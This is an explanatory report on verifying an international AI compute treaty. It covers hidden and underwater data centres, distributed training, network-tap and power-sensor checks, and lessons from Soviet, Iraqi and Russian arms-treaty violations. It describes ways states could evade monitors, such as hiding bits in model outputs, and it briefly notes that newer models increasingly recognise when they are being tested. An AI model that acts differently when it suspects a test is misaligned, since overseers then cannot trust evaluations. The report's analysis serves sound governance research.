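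Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten is inconsistent about one of these totals, moving from locating 98.5% of all existing chips to locating at least 98.5% of China's. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it still had that share in 2029 and hid 1.5% of the world's chips, it would be hiding about a sixth of its own, while American inspectors might believe they had found nearly all of them.

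Plan A also expects governments to locate a much larger share of the world's chips than Epoch AI has. That is reasonable, since owners would have to declare their chips and inspectors could examine sales records. But the estimate assumes the United States carries out the plan well. The AI Futures Project would worry much more about a deal that began after AI systems had started to automate research.

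Hiding chips is also easier than running them in secret. Chips in a warehouse use no power, but running 1.5 million H100s would take about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a project that needed only a quarter as much power would still draw 500 megawatts. The scenario explores a Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which the group expects to fail. The group thinks other countries would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. It expects to be even more confident of this by 2040 because of better monitoring technology and reliable lie detectors, which do not exist yet.

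### Data centres under water

A state might try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them on the seabed. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule of 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether anyone could train a frontier model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

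Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which a submarine cable can easily carry, and the sea would cool it. It would fill 75 to 100 two-megawatt capsules spread over as much as nine hectares. No independently verified underwater capsule has reached two megawatts.

Repairs would be the hardest part of running a computing project under water. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate of faults per chip, training on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians on land fix many of these faults by unplugging, cleaning or replacing a part. Under water, the operator would have to either make difficult repairs or install many spare parts and connections, and training would take much longer.

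Heat would probably not reveal the site. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the surface water as

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × speed of current × width of site × depth of mixing)

A site 100 metres wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat into a current of 0.17 metres a second would warm the water by about 0.3 °C, if the heat mixes through the top 10 metres. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by that much, so a satellite would be likely to detect the warming only in very calm or shallow water. Satellites have tracked the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant releases far more heat and releases it at the surface.

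Sound is a little more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a floating listening device might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so a rival would usually have to place the device inside them. It would then have to work out whether the hum came from a data centre, a wind farm or a ship. A small robot with sonar could identify the source by imaging the seabed, but the site's owner might well detect the robot.

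Teague and colleagues expect investigators to find an underwater project while its owner is building it. The capsules need the sort of factory that makes submarine hulls, and only 14 to 17 countries have one that can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay heavy power cables. Most carry transponders, and radar satellites can pick out a ship that has switched its transponder off. Repair ships would give investigators later chances to find the project. But if the owner laid the cable before monitoring began, or passed it off as part of a wind farm, investigators might see nothing suspicious.

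Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a more practical hiding place. Technicians could reach the chips, and deliveries would attract less attention than a fleet of ships. Investigators might be more likely to find such a site once it was running, but its construction would be less conspicuous.

### Training spread over many small sites

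A state could use thousands of small data centres instead of one large one. Each site would train a copy of the same model on its own portion of the data, and the sites would regularly merge their changes to the model.

Slow connections limit how well training can be spread across many locations. Sending a trillion-parameter model takes about 11 minutes even at 25 gigabits a second, whereas chips inside a data centre exchange results many times a minute. Researchers have found ways to exchange less data less often, though these make training somewhat less efficient. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. The AI Futures Project estimates that someone using ordinary phones and computers would need 5–10% of all those in the world, which no government could arrange in secret. Small sites full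 of AI chips are a more serious possibility.

MIRI's draft treaty prohibited distributed training networks from the beginning but had no good way to catch them. Sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents would not have to register, and if inspectors discovered one, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) describes this as a loophole. It introduces a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks much larger than anyone has tried.

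The results led MIRI to add the memory limit to its draft, since each site in such a network has to hold a large part of the model. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and that the state would need five times as many sites.

MIRI argues that other countries would discover such a network. Technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites, and some would talk. Governments would already have located most of the world's chips, leaving few for the network. Challenge inspections might turn up evidence connecting one site to the rest.

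The point about technicians is the strongest. If there were 20,000 sites and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure per year, investigators would have an 86% chance of finding at least one within a year. They would then have to show that the site was part of a network, and the owner could make that difficult by disguising the traffic. The point about missing chips is weaker. Ten thousand sites with 16 H100s each would use 160,000 chips, well below the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for. Inspections would help only if the suspected country allowed them, and under MIRI's draft the United States and China could each refuse.

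MIRI's argument is also weaker for a few dozen medium-sized sites than for tens of thousands of tiny ones. Medium-sized sites would break the registration rule, so their owner could not claim innocence if inspectors found one. But they would need far fewer technicians than the tiny ones, and better distributed training methods would make them easier to combine.

### How large a project could stay hidden, and for how long

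A state could probably hide 10,000 H100-equivalents for as long as the chips lasted, and one critic of Plan A estimates that they would last about five years. A building that holds that many chips is near the limit of what satellites can pick out, even when nobody is hiding it. A training run on these chips could easily exceed the limit in MIRI's draft, though they would have very little computing power compared with Plan A's declared data centres.

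Between 10,000 and 100,000, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately concealed site, though they think concealment would be difficult at the upper end. A careful government could plausibly keep such a site secret for a year or several years. The evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate, because successfully hidden sites remain unknown and intelligence agencies don't publish what they can detect.

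Several hundred thousand H100-equivalents would be much harder to hide. The smuggling figures suggest that a determined government could obtain that many, but it would also have to power them and either divide them among several sites or build one very conspicuous site. Its rivals would probably find out within a few years. The critic who doubted that chips would last estimated that, in a world that had dismantled its chip factories, spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering even a 100,000-chip project.

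Taking a few years to find a covert project may be too slow. If rivals had a 30% chance of finding it each year, they would need five years to reach an 83% chance, while 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a large training run in three months. How soon rivals need to find the project depends on how much it could achieve with its chips. The AI Futures Project expects that under Plan A, a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would leave plenty of time. Under a halt, or after AI systems had begun to automate research, it might need much less.

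Rivals are most likely to discover a hidden project while its owner is acquiring chips and building the site. A government that expected an agreement could finish this stage before inspectors arrived, as the AI Futures Project assumes China would. Its rivals would therefore do best to start tracing chips and watching construction before negotiations begin.

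## Finding violations at declared sites and in research

A government could locate every one of its rival's data centres and still not know what the chips inside were doing. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. In his guest essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service.

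*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two jobs for inspectors. They have to confirm that the work an owner declares is real and permitted, and that the owner is doing no undeclared work, either in a hidden data centre or with spare capacity at a declared one.

### One check, step by step

Finding violations at declared sites has a fairly clear technical solution, at least in theory. Cankaya describes one in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, and invites experts to find mistakes in it. Suppose a company has declared that its data centre only runs approved models for customers.

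1. A device called a network tap sits on every cable between the company's AI servers and the outside world. It turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing the data at all would change the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the inspectors. The company keeps the original data, with a log of what each batch contained.
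3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The company loads that data into an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, along with the details needed to repeat the work. The computers check that the data fits the hashes, then run the same computation again.
5. They compare the new answer with the recorded one and check that the work was permitted. If everything matches, they report only that the sample passed.

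*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting the trusted computers in a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. Cankaya would keep them in the company's own building, so that no confidential data leaves it even in encrypted form. Each country would supply its own machine, and a result would come out only if the machines' outputs matched.

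The inspectors never see the customers' messages, the company's code or the model. To let the company check that the tap isn't a spying device, a glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives it a copy of everything the tap sends. The company can then recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Neither country has to trust a chip that the other made. That matters because, according to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic devices that both sides trust, and have managed only extremely simple ones. The guards and inspectors on site would still learn some secrets, such as the building's layout.

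A match shows that the declared computation produced the recorded answer. Because the records are chosen at random, the results are also evidence about the records nobody checks. If one record in 1,000 is false, about 3,900 checks give a 98% chance of finding at least one false record, which is the detection rate needed to deter cheating for the largest prize in the earlier examples. If one in 10,000 is false, the same chance requires about 39,000 checks. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day. He also points out that a country that wants to look compliant is easier to stop than an open attacker, because a single failure exposes it.

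A mismatch is harder to interpret. If the company can't produce data that fits the hash, it has failed the check. If the data fits but the second run gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the model, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a memory chip. With a million checks a day, a fault rate of one in a million would cause about one false alarm a day. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every such mismatch as cheating, but excusing them all would let cheaters blame hardware faults. Cankaya wants the two countries to test for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate the rest, but he doesn't specify the procedure.

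### Work that leaves no record

Taps at the edge of a data centre record only the data entering or leaving it. If the company secretly trained a model on some of its chips and kept it inside, every sampled record could still match. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to stop such a model from getting out. Their design depends on physical monitoring, since a technician could otherwise carry the model out on a portable drive.

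The company could also hide information in the answers that its approved models send to customers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give the same answer, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this allows about 0.1 bits of hidden information in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical answers every time would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in 2026. But a hidden model could do research inside the building, and its owner might then need to send out only a few short conclusions.

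Inspectors could catch the hidden work itself by measuring each chip's electricity supply. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran a small model. He trained a detection program on recordings of permitted work, without examples of cheating. He then hid bursts of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary use. The program caught all 188 bursts that the recording captured in full, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

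At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could check for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large training run would involve thousands of them, but Kimpson had only one chip to test. The method also fails if the owner tampers with the reference recordings. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He did not test an owner who adapts its methods to fool the program. That could matter a great deal, because an earlier detector he cites was 98% accurate in ordinary tests but caught only 43% of one disguised kind of training.

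Inspectors could instead make hidden training impractical by keeping the connections between small groups of chips slow. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slow connections would hinder training much more than running models. Experiments described in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support this.

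### Six layers

Baker and colleagues would combine six kinds of check. Three of them rely on technology and three on people.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Inspectors must trust the chip's suppliers, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
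| Sensors such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing at a site | Inspectors need separate trusted computers to re-run samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff are willing to report | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | What spies can observe, intercept or steal | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

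Baker and colleagues think any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. With several layers, a cheater would have to defeat them all. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and failed for unrelated reasons, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time, slightly more than the 83% that deterrence may require. If any trick that defeated one layer also defeated the other two, the chance would stay at 50%.

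Technical and personnel layers can fail independently. A flaw in a chip's security features wouldn't stop a technician from revealing a violation, and a loyal workforce wouldn't reduce the power that a training run draws. The personnel layers are less independent of each other, because a government that chose only loyal staff and coached them would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Taps and sensors also share a weakness, since both are useless if the owner can tamper with them.

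Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but the technical layers would need more. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. Their study is a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

### How soon the technology could be ready

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, assessed in July 2025 which AI agreements governments could verify. They judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of intense work would probably make it possible. They deliberately made unfavourable assumptions: that developers could spread training over many sites at little cost, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that the rules might have to cover secret military work.

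In one of their two schemes, governments would fit data centres with new network hardware and build the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. The other scheme also needs a neutral data centre but uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that lets them process private data and prove which program they ran. It could start sooner, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust it, because they would have to believe that a commercial manufacturer could resist hacking by other governments and pressure from its own.

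The forecast also requires political will, and there is little sign of it. Even the incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI, but that is far from each country letting the other's inspectors attach devices to its servers. Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western authors, explores what the two countries could verify together.

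The hardware is at an early stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose is still a design, though they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about tapping the much faster links between chips. Ansari writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that policy proposals rely on hardware mechanisms that engineers have largely not examined. The trusted facility has one encouraging precedent. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on private data from several organisations, and that all three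 could inspect the code.

If governments signed an agreement before the technology was ready, they could require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't adequately check, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes. This method is cruder, but inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off. The owner loses the use of the chip, though, so members would give up much more under an early agreement than under a later one.

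### Watching research

Even a record of every large data centre would miss the small experiments that are hard to restrict under MIRI's draft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, which would fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

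Scher does see some advantages for inspectors. Many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Probably only tens of thousands of people are capable of advancing frontier AI, few enough to keep track of. Scher guesses that if governments made such research a crime, the total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take at least ten years. But AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, and a covert project could copy them instead of recruiting people who might talk.

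Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research or to make such research less likely. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern declared organisations such as today's AI companies, and five concern the use of monitored chips. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. He ranked the entries within each group by informal judgement, without tests, weighing their likely effectiveness against drawbacks such as difficulty and loss of privacy.

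He puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. The commission funds these rewards from the penalties it collects, so the members of an AI agreement would probably have to find the money elsewhere.

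Such protections could help a lot and still leave a small team fairly safe from exposure. At the earlier odds of 1 in 1,000 per person, a project known to 20 people has a 2% chance of exposure a year. If rewards and asylum made each person ten times as likely to talk, the chance would rise to 18% a year and 45% over three years, still well short of 83%.

Intelligence gathering comes next, followed by interviews with researchers and officials. Interviews would be easy to start, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff. Scher suggests a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. This would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but few researchers would reveal a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

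Scher prefers automated checks at declared organisations. An AI system could read all the code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would keep most commercial secrets from human inspectors. Another could look for banned research in the work people give to AI models. Both methods depend on the checks covering everything and on nobody tricking the AI that does them.

Scher also thinks highly of reviewing training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A covert team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips and then need a large declared cluster to use it fully. Inspectors who found the method in the training code would have grounds to ask where it came from. A project with its own large hidden data centre could avoid this check, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research limits too.

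### What DeepSeek-R1 revealed

Arnold also bases his objection to MAIM on the importance of research. He argues that rivals who watch chips, computing power and data centres may misjudge how close a country is to superintelligence, because algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data matter too. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. By his account, the company spent much less money and needed much less infrastructure than American frontier developers, partly because of better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and he quotes a report that senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

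Satellites would probably not have given advance warning of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Roughly 1,450 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform that many in two months, and a building with so few chips looks much like its neighbours.

But DeepSeek had been open about its work. It released V3 a month before R1, with a report on its methods and the computing power it used, and let the public try an early version of R1 in November. An analyst who read the report and tested the models could have seen that DeepSeek was getting unusually good results from modest hardware. The officials seem to have missed the significance of public information more than they lacked information. Arnold himself counts the openness of Chinese developers as an advantage for American intelligence.

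His example does show that the number of chips a country owns is a poor guide to the quality of its models, though it is a better guide to whether a developer can exceed a limit on training. Inspectors with access to DeepSeek's cluster could have seen that V3 exceeded the limit in MIRI's draft, even if they didn't understand the company's methods.

Inspectors could also test finished models for abilities that the declared computation doesn't explain. Scher includes this among his 28 mechanisms, and testing R1 this way might well have prompted questions. But the developer has to hand over the model, and newer models are increasingly able to recognise a test, which makes the results less reliable.

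A government that wanted to hide similar progress would not let its researchers publish it. Their silence might be a clue, as it was in 1942 when Flyorov noticed that fission papers had stopped appearing. But a treaty like MIRI's would require researchers everywhere to stop publishing this kind of work, so their silence would no longer show who was still doing it.

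## What past arms treaty violations show

No AI treaty exists yet, and engineers have barely tested the inspection methods that researchers propose for one, so the best evidence on how governments cheat comes from older arms treaties. The Soviet Union built biological weapons after promising not to, and put a radar where a treaty forbade it. Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear bomb, and Russia developed a banned missile. Historians know a good deal about these cases because insiders talked and some of the governments' own files became public.

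### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. The Soviet Union signed it just as it was starting a huge new weapons programme based on genetic engineering.

According to Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet Union decided between 1969 and 1971 to expand its biological weapons program. Soviet generals believed the United States was ahead in military technology, and their troops had recently fought China on the border. But much of the pressure came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Communist Party's leaders. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov seems to have realised that the leaders would pay to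 modernise it only if they got weapons in return. Several scientists said he wanted influence and money to hand out, and had no interest in the weapons. Calculations that treat a state as one player weighing gains against penalties leave out this kind of motive.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and let reporters watch it destroy its stocks, but this didn't reassure Moscow. Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB told Soviet scientists that the American work was continuing in secret. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false. But Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that American double agents had been telling Moscow the same thing, so some of the suspicion may have been sincere. If so, the agents undermined their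 own government's effort to reassure Moscow.

The Soviet bioweapons programme was easy to disguise because the same equipment can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on it under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a pharmaceutical organisation.

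In 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, American and Soviet officials argued over the outbreak until the Soviet Union collapsed. The Americans had good reason to be suspicious but no right to visit the laboratory.

The proof came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes and asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

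History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that Soviet leaders rebuffed British and American protests while debating among themselves how to keep hiding their biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention and ordered the work to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to denying the violation, and Zilinskas believes that parts of the programme survive. The convention remains in force, but an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

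### Iraq's programme beside the inspected reactors

Iraq cheated on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at its Tuwaitha research centre, which inspectors visited twice a year. Under the treaty, it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the agency's inspectors examined little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb.

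International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors routinely checked the material that Iraq declared, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992). The agency could have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country, and no government had asked it to in Iraq. Davis and Kay, who served on the teams that later uncovered the weapons program, estimate that it cost $5–10 billion over ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. By 1991 Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

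Foreign experts missed Iraq's uranium enrichment program partly because they were watching for more modern methods. Iraq relied mainly on large electromagnets, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Export controls did not cover the necessary parts. European foundries cast the iron cores of the magnets in a rough shape that gave no hint of their purpose, and Iraqi workshops finished them. Modern electronics also made the old method more productive than the experts expected.

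Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had a 175-megawatt substation, about enough for a data centre with 100,000 H100s. It had no air defences and few of the fences that normally surround a secret plant, because the army had closed off the whole area. During the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts knew about the buildings but thought they might house centrifuges or missile production. Then an American plane, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets. When hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment, the Americans realised how important the site was.

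The ceasefire gave inspectors far greater powers than the treaty had. Their first team, in May 1991, found buildings that the Iraqis had stripped and partly demolished. But the inspectors noticed that Tarmiya had much more electricity than it needed to make transformers, its declared purpose. An Iraqi electrical engineer defected during their visit and described the magnet project. Satellites also photographed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which turned out to be parts of the magnets.

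Inspectors went to a military camp in June to see the equipment, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another camp. Guards stopped them again, so two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back of the camp. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the camp to photograph the convoy, and Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq declared its enrichment work nine days later.

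Iraq's declaration was incomplete. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then took inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family, where they found more than 100 trunks and boxes of documents and other material. Iraq also admitted to a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been checking. The IAEA concluded that only wartime damage had stopped the programme. Inspectors had known exactly how much of this fuel Iraq had, but Iraq could still have seized it between their visits. A government that had declared all its AI chips could likewise seize them between inspections.

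Iraqi officials told inspectors that they started the secret programme because Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. To Davis and Kay, the officials seemed to imply that "we hadn't cheated yet" when the reactor was bombed, but the two say that nobody knows what Iraq originally intended. The explanation is self-serving, but it should worry supporters of deterrence by sabotage, because Israel destroyed a reactor that inspectors knew about and Iraq responded by moving to methods that nobody was watching for.

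### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the superpowers to build any new early-warning radars on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A radar in the interior could help guide interceptors for a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia.

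Builders had been working on the Soviet radar station for several years before its discovery. The Soviet foreign minister later compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids, but clouds and the long northern night had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

The Soviet Union gained little from breaking the treaty. American officials feared that the radar would manage a missile defence for much of Soviet Asia. But *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a secret 1986 CIA report that correctly concluded the radar was meant to close a gap in the warning system. The builders had chosen the illegal site because it was close to transport and somewhat cheaper than a lawful site on the border.

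Moscow could not hide the radar, so it lied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, admitted in an internal note that the radar broke the treaty. The next year a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, got permission to show it to members of the US Congress, who took more than 1,000 photographs. Two months later, senior ministers were still recommending that Moscow seek American concessions in return for doing anything about the radar.

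The American government took just as long to settle on a policy. Some Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit violations of its own to compensate, while the arms-control agency wanted Moscow to resolve old complaints before signing anything new. Five years after the discovery, a Pentagon-led group was still studying possible responses, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported.

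The Soviet government publicly admitted the violation in October 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. By then it badly wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which the United States had refused to conclude while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness also helped, and a future violator might not have a leader like him.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations in 1991. Probably by the mid-2000s, it had begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

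The fullest official account of how Russia violated the INF Treaty is ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 briefing by the head of American intelligence. The treaty allowed a country to test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put them on ships or aircraft. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful to an observer who didn't know about the other, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia was also testing permitted missiles at the same site, which provided further cover.

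AI developers could use a similar trick. Several laboratories could each train part of a system within the legal limit and combine the parts later. Inspectors who checked each training run separately would find no violation.

American officials had concerns about Russian missile activity by 2008 and began telling members of Congress in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests that the six-year delay may have occurred because American agencies disagreed about the missile's capabilities, or because Russia did not test it beyond 500 kilometres until around 2012.

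Russia denied the allegations and kept asking for more information, which Coats interpreted as trying to find out how the Americans knew. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, and then it claimed that the range was under 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it put the missile's canister on display. American officials did not attend, because looking at a canister does not reveal a missile's range.

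By then Russia had several battalions of the missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, leaving both countries free to build such weapons. Russia had gained the ability to threaten European targets without using up its long-range missiles. However, James Mattis had said in early 2017, shortly before he became US defence secretary, that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

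### Seven inspections or three

In the 1963 test-ban talks, one side offered three inspections a year, the other wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

The choice between three and seven inspections may have mattered less than it seemed. As a rough example, suppose instruments detected 100 suspicious tremors a year, one of which was a nuclear test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. If better seismometers ruled out 90 of the others, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. In this example, better instruments would have helped much more than four extra visits.

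AI inspectors would also need spies, electricity records or informants to know where to look. If a real data centre were hidden among 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings, each year's 20 challenge inspections under MIRI's draft would have only about a 2% chance of finding it at random.

The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no clear violation of any nuclear test ban that took effect. But the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, and both superpowers used them to keep developing weapons. Countries might comply similarly well with an AI treaty that covered only large data centres, while research continued in small laboratories.

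The superpowers accepted much closer inspection under the INF Treaty. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, checking the trucks that left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) opens with this example. The Americans had to make sure no truck carried the banned SS-20 missile. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, and part of it looked much like part of the SS-20, so satellite photographs alone might not have been enough to tell them apart.

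Inspections at the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk worked because missiles are large and trucks had to pass through them. The closest equivalent at a data centre is a network tap, but a technician could carry a model out on a small drive, and a model can also be used without leaving the data centre.

The inspectors at Votkinsk could not have discovered the 9M729, because another firm designed it and the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, a few years before the secret work probably began. Permanent inspections might have deterred Russia or made its work harder, but only if inspectors could also visit sites where they did not expect to find missiles.

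### Which lessons carry over to AI

| Violation | Began | What exposed it | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1972 | A defector in 1989, after a decade of suspicion | Yeltsin ordered an end in 1992 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Early 1980s | A lost war, inspections and a defector in 1991 | 1991 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Late 1970s | A satellite in 1983 | Dismantling began in 1990 |
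| 9M729 missile | Mid-2000s | American intelligence, between 2008 and 2014 | It didn't; the treaty ended in 2019 |

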